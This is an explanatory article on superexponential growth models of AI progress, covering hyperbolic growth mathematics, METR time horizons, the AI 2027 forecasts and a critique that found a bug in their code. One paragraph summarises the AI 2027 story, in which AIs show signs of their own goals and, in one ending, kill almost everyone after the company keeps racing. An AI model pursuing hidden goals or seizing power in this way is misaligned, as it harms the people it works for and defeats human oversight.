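# Superexponential growth models of AI progress

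## What is superexponential growth?

Superexponential growth models of AI progress are forecasts in which AI ability grows at a rising relative rate, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The best known model underlies AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Forecasters who build such models expect very capable AI much sooner than they would if they extended the same data at a constant growth rate. Researchers had applied the same mathematics to world population and the world economy before it was used to forecast AI.

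### Growth rates and doublings

The relative growth rate of a quantity x is its growth per unit of time divided by its current size, or (dx/dt)/x. A town of 1,000 people that gains 50 in a year and a city of a million that gains 50,000 both grow at a relative rate of 5% a year.

Under linear growth, x gains the same amount every year, so its relative growth rate falls as x gets bigger. Under exponential growth the relative rate stays constant and every doubling takes equally long (about 69 years at 1% a year). Under superexponential growth the relative rate itself rises. Here are three quantities that start at 100 and all grow by 50% in the first year:

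| Year | Linear | Growth in the year | Exponential | Growth in the year | Superexponential | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 150 | 50% | 150 | 50% | 150 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 33% | 225 | 50% | 240 | 60% |
| 3 | 250 | 25% | 338 | 50% | 408 | 70% |
| 4 | 300 | 20% | 506 | 50% | 734 | 80% |
| 5 | 350 | 17% | 759 | 50% | 1,395 | 90% |

The exponential and superexponential columns differ by only 7% after two years, which measurement noise would easily hide, but by nearly a factor of two after five years.

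Exponential and superexponential growth can both be slow. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, and a superexponential quantity can grow slowly for a very long time. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) describes the world economy as an example of the latter. Its earliest doublings perhaps took millennia, while the one that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

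### Hyperbolic growth and the finite sum

The usual formula for superexponential growth is

dx/dt = c·x^(1+a), with c and a above 0.

Dividing both sides by x gives a relative growth rate of c·x^a, so the quantity grows faster because it is larger. (With a = 0 the rate is just c, and growth is exponential.) If x starts at x₀, the solution is

x(t) = (x₀^(−a) − a·c·t)^(−1/a).

The expression in the brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = x₀^(−a)/(a·c), when x becomes infinite. Growth is called hyperbolic when it reaches infinity at a finite date like this, and the date is called a singularity.

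It is easier to see why this happens by counting doublings. Under the formula, going from x to 2x takes a time of

x^(−a)·(1 − 2^(−a))/(a·c).

Replacing x with 2x multiplies the doubling time by 2^(−a), so this factor, the doubling ratio, relates the length of each doubling to the one before. When a is above 0, the ratio is below 1, and the doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum equal to the first doubling time divided by (1 − the ratio).

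Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one is 20% shorter. The doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. The first ten doublings multiply the starting value by about a thousand and finish by month 54. The next ten take less than six months and bring the total growth factor to about a million. At a constant 12 months per doubling, the first ten would take ten years.

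The end date is very sensitive to the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last (a ratio of 0.9), the doubling times add up to 120 months. If each is 30% shorter, they add up to 40. A forecaster who can't tell whether the ratio is 0.8 or 0.9 can only place the end date between five and ten years away.

Not every superexponential curve reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, x = exp(t²) has a relative growth rate of 2t, which rises forever. Starting from t = 0, the second doubling of x takes 41% as long as the first, but the third takes 77% as long as the second and the tenth 95% as long as the ninth. The ratio approaches 1 and the doubling times have an infinite sum, so x is finite on every date. Roodman notes that double exponentials (an exponential in the exponent of another exponential) also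 grow ever faster without reaching a singularity. An accelerating trend therefore does not by itself imply a finite end date. The end date follows from the further assumption that the doubling ratio stays constant, or at least stays clear of 1, and a record of a few doublings can hardly settle whether it will.

### What the infinity means

The best-known hyperbolic forecast predicted that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made it in 1960 by fitting a hyperbolic formula to some 2,000 years of population estimates. They chose the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that the paper's real margin of error was five and a half years either way. On the predicted date, a little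 over 8 billion people were alive.

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation gave fairly accurate populations through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. The relative growth rate had peaked decades earlier. Hüsler and Sornette's *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) puts the peak in 1964. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts it in 1970, about 80 years before the singularity in its own fit, dated to 2052 ± 10 years. Population thus stayed close to the hyperbolic curve for more than two decades after the mechanism behind the curve had stopped working. To tell whether a superexponential trend is continuing, one has to look at the growth rate, because the level departs from the trend only later.

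Demographers had attacked the 1960 paper as bad mathematics producing nonsense. Hüsler and Sornette reply that nobody should take the singularity literally, because infinities do not exist on a finite Earth. They read it as a sign that the system is heading for a change of regime. That seems right, but the formula gives neither the date of the change nor what comes after it, and for population the change came some sixty years before the original doomsday. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect broadly the same for AI. They write that frictions in finite systems typically bring growth rates down far before the singularity, bending the curve into an S, but that it is unknown where those frictions begin for AI research.

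The model has failed by the point where it predicts infinity. The earlier part of the curve is still usable, and AI forecasters use it up to some level of ability that matters.

### The quantities that forecasters track

People can be counted. AI ability is harder, and forecasters lean on a handful of measures.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes.

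METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do well-specified tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI several times on the same tasks. Then it fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t),

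where p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, and α and β are numbers fitted for each AI. The 50% horizon is the t at which the fitted curve crosses p = 0.5. The 80% horizon is shorter, since the AI has to be more reliable.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

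The numbers are also rough. METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider ones for the strongest models. It also reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). By May the larger suite was also too easy for the best models, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

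The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and merges 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one score. Single benchmarks are useful only for a while, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by stitching benchmarks together through the models that took more than one of them. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and model the score as

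score = σ(α·(C − D)),

where σ is again an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The dates of the models play no part in the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. It measures the inputs to AI rather than its outputs. If a better algorithm reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, effective compute triples on the same machines. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, and round the product down to tenfold growth a year.

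Labor uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work researchers get done. With a labor uplift of 2, a team finishes in one month what would have taken two months without AI. Overall progress speeds up by less, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI help does not increase.

### Why the scale matters

Whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale of the measure. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity, plotted against time, is a straight line whose slope is the relative growth rate. If growth is superexponential, the logarithm still curves upward, so forecasters plot time horizons on a logarithmic axis and look for a bend.

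Time horizon and effective compute both have a natural zero, so it is meaningful to say that either has doubled. ECI has no natural zero, so percentage changes in it don't measure AI progress. Ho and colleagues point out that the model fits equally well if the same constant is added to every capability and every difficulty, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes shrink to match. Epoch AI fixed the numbers by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, a rise from 140 to 154 is a gain of 10%. If Epoch AI had set both anchors 100 points lower, the same rise would run from 40 to 54, a gain of 35%.

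Relative growth therefore has no meaning on ECI, and acceleration can only mean that scores rise by more points per year than before. Epoch AI reports that since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without that training. The newer trend is a straight line, so the acceleration is the single increase from 6 to 14 points a year.

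The same progress can look linear on one measure and exponential on another. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, it put the rate at about 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, steady progress on ECI is exponential growth in time horizon. But the rate may not hold. If later doublings took only 4 points, then 3, the time horizon would grow superexponentially while ECI kept rising linearly. There is already evidence that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

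### Two reasons for doublings to shorten

The time a doubling takes equals the amount of progress it needs divided by the pace at which researchers make progress. The forecasts combine a claim about the amount with a claim about the pace.

One claim is that later doublings of the time horizon need less progress than earlier ones. An AI that can handle month-long projects may have little left to learn before it can handle two-month ones. The time horizon would then double faster and faster even if research continued at the same speed.

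The other claim is that AI speeds up the research. Better AI does more of the work of improving AI, which brings still better AI sooner, and more copies of it. Genewein and colleagues identify this loop as the only factor that could in principle make AI capabilities grow superexponentially. Such a loop can make growth superexponential even if neither half would do so alone. In Hüsler and Sornette's model of population and technology, population grows exponentially if technology is fixed, and technology grows more slowly than that if population is fixed. When each feeds the other, both go to infinity on the same date. Whether the feedback in AI research is strong enough depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

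Some invented numbers show how the two claims interact. The first doubling takes 12 months in every row:

| Assumption | Second doubling | Third doubling | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling needs 20% less progress; research pace constant | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 60 months |
| Each doubling needs the same progress; research pace rises 25% per doubling | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 60 months |
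| Both | 7.7 months | 4.9 months | 33 months |

Combining the claims multiplies the ratios (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and makes the date more than two years earlier. Because the top two rows are identical, forecasters cannot tell from time horizons alone which claim is true, however precise the measurements are. They also need to measure the research itself. If doublings are getting easier, time horizons should grow faster while effective compute grows at the same rate as before. If AI is speeding up the research, software efficiency should also improve faster, and labor uplift should be well above 1.

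## How did AI 2027 build its forecast?

The forecast behind AI 2027 allows for both easier doublings and faster research.

### The scenario and its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI models to build better ones. Early in 2027 China steals one of these models. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding its best engineer does, far faster and more cheaply, and by December it has an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The AIs show signs of having their own goals. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing anyway, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other it slows down for a few months and switches to safer methods, which work. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, did much of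 the modelling with Nikola Jurkovic, who worked at METR and is not an author of the story. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote other parts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

The authors thought 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they gave a 50% chance) were later because AI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for general AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario. According to a reply in *Comments on AI 2027*, every author gave at least roughly a 20% chance of a superhuman coder arriving by 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.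 The team had kept 2027 partly because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and partly because changing it would have been annoying.

The story in AI 2027 was not derived from its models, which mostly explain the authors' reasoning. On AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, Lifland said that the team finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts late, when moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Even so, an early version of the timelines model helped bring Lifland's median for general AI forward from 2035 to 2032, and the argument behind the second model below helped push Kokotajlo's back from 2027 to 2028.

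### Extending the time horizon

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when the leading company will have a superhuman coder. To meet the paper's definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The AI has to implement experiments, but people may still choose which ones to run.

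The simpler of their two models extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for such an AI. These are its inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% time horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
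| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Chance of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% |
| Chance of subexponential growth | 10% | 10% |
| Added for cost and speed | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Subtracted for unreleased models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. The distribution of those dates is the forecast. Most of the ranges are lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The median is then the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. For example, a range from one month to 1,200 years has a median of 10 years.

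The starting horizon is METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The required horizon is much harder to estimate, and the two forecasters' medians differ by a factor of about 80. Lifland thought that an AI would be good enough if it could reliably do six-month projects in a real company. But METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real work, and the people who set the human times were often new to the code. On problems in METR's own code, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. Lifland therefore guessed that six months of real work might correspond to ten years on an extension of METR's scale. The range extends to 1,200 years for the same reason. According to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an AI might need a horizon that long on METR's tasks to have one of a few months in real life. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers scored a horizon of only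 about 90 minutes, so AI might overtake people at many coding tasks quite early.

Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months as a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and faster recent trends. The doubling time was 3.5 months in METR's data from 2024 on, which has few points, and 2.5 months on another coding benchmark. They had therefore allowed for some acceleration before choosing the shape of the curve.

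In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a doubling ratio of 0.9. In the subexponential case, each takes 10% more. Lifland and Jurkovic favoured superexponential over subexponential growth because the recent trend was faster, and because going from one-month to two-month tasks seemed easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland told AXRP that superexponential growth seemed right in theory but had little empirical support, and that many people disagreed with it. As a compromise, the forecast gave it the same weight as exponential growth.

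Lifland's median values show how much the shape matters. All task lengths are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. Ten years is then 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon of 15 minutes, and reaching it takes about 16.3 doublings. At a constant doubling time that comes to

16.3 × 4.5 ≈ 73 months.

If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/(1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months,

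which is about 37 months for n = 16.3. Counting from March 2025, the constant trend reaches ten years in April 2031 and the shrinking one in April 2028. As n grows, 0.9^n goes to zero, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. (In the subexponential case ten years would take about 168 months.) None of these figures includes any speed-up of research by AI.

Here is the same calculation for other requirements:

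| Horizon required | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 6.0 | 27 months | 21 months |
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the requirement shifts the date by more than two years under exponential growth, but by only eight months under superexponential growth. In the superexponential case, raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 adds only four more months. The date then depends little on the requirement, which is very uncertain, but heavily on the doubling ratio, and Lifland told AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set. The starting doubling time still matters just as much, because every figure in the last two columns is proportional to it. With METR's long-run doubling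 time of seven months, the exponential case would take 114 months instead of 73, and that 41-month difference is larger than the one between the two curves.

A superhuman coder must also be fast and cheap, and Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that getting from human speed and cost to the required levels would take about 6.9 months. They added only 4 months to the forecast because the AIs in METR's tests were already faster and cheaper than people. They then subtracted 1.2 months because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. This brings the worked example to about 76 months with exponential growth and 40 with superexponential growth.

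### Adding faster research

So far, a month has meant a month of progress at the 2024 pace. AI 2027 then converts these months into calendar months, assuming that AI speeds up research along the way.

The conversion uses what AI 2027 calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. If a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it, the multiplier is 1.5. This is a stricter measure than labor uplift because it includes the time spent waiting for experiments. The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, which in the model makes up half of AI progress in 2024. The other half comes from more computing power, so with a multiplier of m, AI as a whole advances at (1 + m)/2 times the 2024 pace.

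Lifland expected a superhuman coder to bring a multiplier of 8.5 (2.5 to 40), and Jurkovic 5.5 (2 to 20). In between, the multiplier climbs as the gap closes. In Lifland and Jurkovic's own example it starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, and their intended formula was

m = 1 + 0.1 × 75^f,

where f is the share of the gap that AI has already crossed. Halfway, m is 1.87 and AI advances at 1.4 times the 2024 pace. At the end it advances at 4.75 times that pace. Averaged over the whole path, a gap takes about 65% as long as it would without the speed-up. (The published code shortened it further, because of a bug.)

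The two accelerations multiply. In the superexponential case, the first doubling takes about four and a half months. The sixteenth would take less than one month at the 2024 pace of research, but research is by then more than four times faster, so it takes about six days.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in which the forecasters look back at the original model, gives the dates that it produced with every input at its median. Here they are beside the dates from the worked example:

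| | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| No research speed-up | July 2031 | July 2028 |
| With research speed-up, as published | September 2028 | January 2027 |

Either acceleration alone roughly halves the wait for a superhuman coder, from 76 months after March 2025 to about 40, and both together cut it to 22. The dates with only one acceleration (top right and bottom left) are just two months apart. With these median inputs, a superhuman coder arrives around the start of 2027 only if both accelerations are included.

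The effects multiply because the speed-up depends only on the share of the gap that AI has crossed, so a twelve-year gap and a three-year gap shrink by the same proportion. Lifland and Jurkovic chose this interpolation with almost no data on how much an AI partway to a superhuman coder would speed up research. The 2028 and 2027 dates in the bottom row therefore depend on a guess about the endpoint and a convenient curve leading up to it.

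### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on the second model. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks used to score both human experts and AIs. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks and counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 with repeated attempts, close to the median human's 0.66 after eight hours. An S-shaped curve through past high scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

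An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still be far from replacing engineers. The tasks need little knowledge of large codebases, for instance, and they come with automatic scoring. The model therefore lists what is missing, and each forecaster estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace every gap would take:

| Gap | Lifland (80% interval) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 | 12.7 |
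| Larger codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 | 14.7 |

Median estimates for the gaps add up to about 75 months for the forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared with 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. The true median of each total is somewhat higher, since all the ranges extend further above their medians than below. Much of the difference comes from the gap for working without feedback. Lifland thought that an AI able to do long projects would have picked up most of the skills for vaguer ones, but acknowledged that he had been surprised before by how much faster AI improves on tasks that are easy to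 check.

The simulation adds up the gaps and then applies the research speed-up as before. It also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, when Lifland and Jurkovic expected investment to become harder to increase, and slows the growth of the research workforce from about 2028. Only the first gap uses the superexponential curve for time horizons, while the others are direct guesses in months.

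Listing the gaps separately makes a disagreement easier to locate than combining everything into one required horizon, but most of the estimates have very little data behind them. For example, Lifland estimated three months for larger codebases. He started with two doublings of about three months each, then halved the total because the coding part would go faster if nothing else were getting harder.

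### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and forecast what happens next if the computing power used for training stops growing. They define three further milestones. The superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments. The superintelligent AI researcher has a lead over the best human researcher that is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals in every cognitive task.

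For each step they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, and then divided by a progress multiplier that rises along the way:

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of none | March 2027, assumed | March 2027 |
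| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

Take the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher. If the multiplier rises exponentially from 25 to 250 as researchers cross the gap, 19 years of human-only work takes

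(19/25) × (1 − 1/10)/ln 10 ≈ 0.3 years.

The human-only times grow about fivefold from one step to the next, because software research has diminishing returns. The multiplier grows by factors of 5, 10 and 8, enough to keep the calendar time from growing. The last step, which would take 95 years of human-only work, takes about two months.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, each doubling of the multiplier took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before. This growth is also superexponential, and it accelerates faster than the time horizon growth in Lifland and Jurkovic's model, which used a ratio of 0.9. If the ratio stayed at 0.7 forever, infinitely many doublings would take only 3.3 times as long as the first. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the multiplier to level off. They say they are very uncertain about where, though their best guess is well above 1,000.

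The multipliers come from small surveys and a good deal of judgment. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because experiments still take time to run and someone still has to decide which to run. For the superhuman AI researcher, they tried three methods. One multiplied together the speedups from each way such an AI would help and gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The other two relied on surveys of AI researchers and gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. The agreement between these two is weaker support than it looks, because both used the same estimate of how much a company would gain if everyone were as good as its best researcher. That estimate came partly from eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

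The figure of 250 comes from extrapolating the same survey beyond the human range. The friends' answers implied that replacing all median researchers with top ones would make progress 3.25 times faster through better choice of experiments alone. A superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two such jumps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so AI 2027 multiplied 25 by 10. Nobody has observed a researcher at that level, so there is nothing to check the number against.

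### The forecasts of April and May 2025

Lifland revised both timelines models on 7 May 2025, about a month after publication, in response to feedback. These are the medians for a superhuman coder, with 80% intervals:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Time-horizon extension, May | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | – | – |
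| Benchmarks and gaps, April | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | – | – |
| All things considered, April | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The last row gives each forecaster's overall estimate, which also allows for wars, economic trouble and mistakes in the models. Each of the three estimates is later than that forecaster's model medians.

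Between April and May, the most likely year in Lifland's time-horizon model moved from 2026 to 2027. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, it was 2027 in April, but 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely in the May forecast. The most likely year moved by at most a year, while the medians moved by well over a year, so a headline that gives only the most likely year leaves out most of the change.

The biggest change in May was a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research. The April version let AI speed up software progress without making further progress any harder. Correcting this added 13 months to the time-horizon median and 8 months to the other median. Lifland also let the chance of superexponential growth rise during each run instead of fixing it at the start. It begins at 25% and increases as the horizon gets longer, which added another 5 months to the time-horizon median.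 The remaining changes were small, and some moved the date earlier.

### How much depends on the acceleration

In the appendix to the May update, Lifland tested how much of the result comes from each of two sources of superexponential growth: the curve on which longer tasks become easier to add, and the research speed-up. Lifland reran the models without that curve, without the speed-up and without either, and also with every run superexponential from the start. The shape of the curve mattered much more in the time-horizon model than in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, while the research speed-up was important in both.

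The assumption that doublings get easier matters more in the time-horizon model, where the curve covers nearly the whole distance to a superhuman coder. With median inputs and the published speed-up, it moves the April result 20 months earlier, from September 2028 to January 2027. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, it affects one of seven gaps. Someone who rejects the assumption can therefore still get a fairly early date from that model, but only by accepting its short guesses for the other gaps and a large speed-up from AI that is not yet a superhuman coder.

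Lifland also warned against changing the inputs one at a time. The arguments for superexponential growth are stronger at long horizons, so anyone who starts the model from a much shorter horizon should also lower the chance that growth is already superexponential at that point. Otherwise each doubling takes less time than the last however short the starting horizon is, and even an AI that could barely handle a few seconds of work would seem to be only a few years from a ten-year horizon.

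## What did critics find wrong with the AI 2027 calculation?

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), by titotal, criticized these models in detail two months after the scenario was published. Titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the write-up and the roughly 300 lines of code behind it. Lifland checked a draft of the critique for factual errors, then posted a first answer with Kokotajlo. AI Futures Project published its full answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December 2025.

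Most of the objections concern the simpler model, which extends METR's time-horizon trend. Titotal used median inputs instead of running the full simulation. The forecasters checked this shortcut and found that it hardly changes the predicted date.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The superexponential curve becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of the starting time horizon or the required one. As titotal pointed out, an AI starting with a one-nanosecond horizon would still pass a trillion-year threshold before the end of 2029.

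Here is how long it takes to reach Lifland's ten-year requirement from different starting horizons, using the median doubling time and no research speed-up:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12.3 | 55 months | 33 months |
| 15 minutes (actual) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 32.2 | 145 months | 43 months |
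| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Peter Johnson, another critic, ran the superexponential part of the simulation with starting time horizons of 15 milliseconds and 4 hours. The predicted dates barely changed, even though the two horizons differ by a factor of about a million. A Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the whole model, including the runs without superexponential growth. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

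Lifland at first defended these results, arguing that a shift in the median from 2027 to 2035 showed meaningful sensitivity. He then agreed that the model behaves unreasonably when the horizon starts very low, because its parameters were effectively hard-coded to the current horizon.

The December reply explains how to fix this. If doublings get faster as AI gets more capable, the doubling time depends on the horizon, not the date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the curve to the right. By this rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 milliseconds would have a doubling time of about two years and would need about 16 years to reach a horizon of 15 minutes.

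That answers the nanosecond example, but Johnson's underlying complaint still holds. In the superexponential runs, the forecast date depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10% figure. It hardly depends on how far AI is from a superhuman coder, though a reader would expect the forecast to measure that distance and how fast AI is closing it. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reason for choosing 10% and no range around it. Lifland added a range in May, which moved the median by only a month, but a range centred on a guess can't show whether the guess is right. He also agreed with Johnson that the write-up should have stated the importance of superexponential growth more prominently.

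### Running the model backwards

Titotal ran the simulation in reverse to test whether it gave sensible results for the years before its early 2025 start. It should have, because nothing special happened to AI research at that point. The reversed simulation implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The reversed simulation also gave progress multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI had once slowed researchers down.

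Titotal blamed the formula for the research speed-up, which had little justification in the write-up. The forecasters later found that the code didn't contain the formula they had intended, m = 1 + 0.1 × 75^f, where f is the share of the gap already crossed. The published version was

m = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^f.

The intended version takes away the 1 that stands for unaided human research, lets only AI's contribution grow exponentially, and then adds the 1 back. The published code let the whole multiplier grow exponentially:

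| Share of the gap crossed | Published code | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (the past) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two versions agree at both ends, so anyone who checked only the inputs could easily miss the bug. In between, the published code made AI far too helpful too early. Fixing the bug moves the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. Lifland took responsibility for the bug. His account of his intent is believable because the code stored each multiplier with the 1 already subtracted, which would be odd if he had never meant to use it in that form.

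After the fix, the multiplier can't fall below 1 however far back the model runs. The forecasters also compared it with six people's estimates of past multipliers and found that it fell within the range of uncertainty. The six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three junior researchers working with AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the true values, so the comparison shows only that the model is now consistent with its makers' beliefs. That resolves titotal's objection that the model contradicted those beliefs.

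Titotal also extended the time horizon curves backwards and found that the superexponential curve fitted METR's past data badly and the exponential one somewhat better. The forecasters reproduced this result, but found that fixing the bug reversed it. The superexponential curve then fits well, while the exponential curve misses the three earliest models but does better from 2024 on. The forecasters attributed the good fit largely to luck, because they had not run this test before publishing, and said they would have caught the bug if they had.

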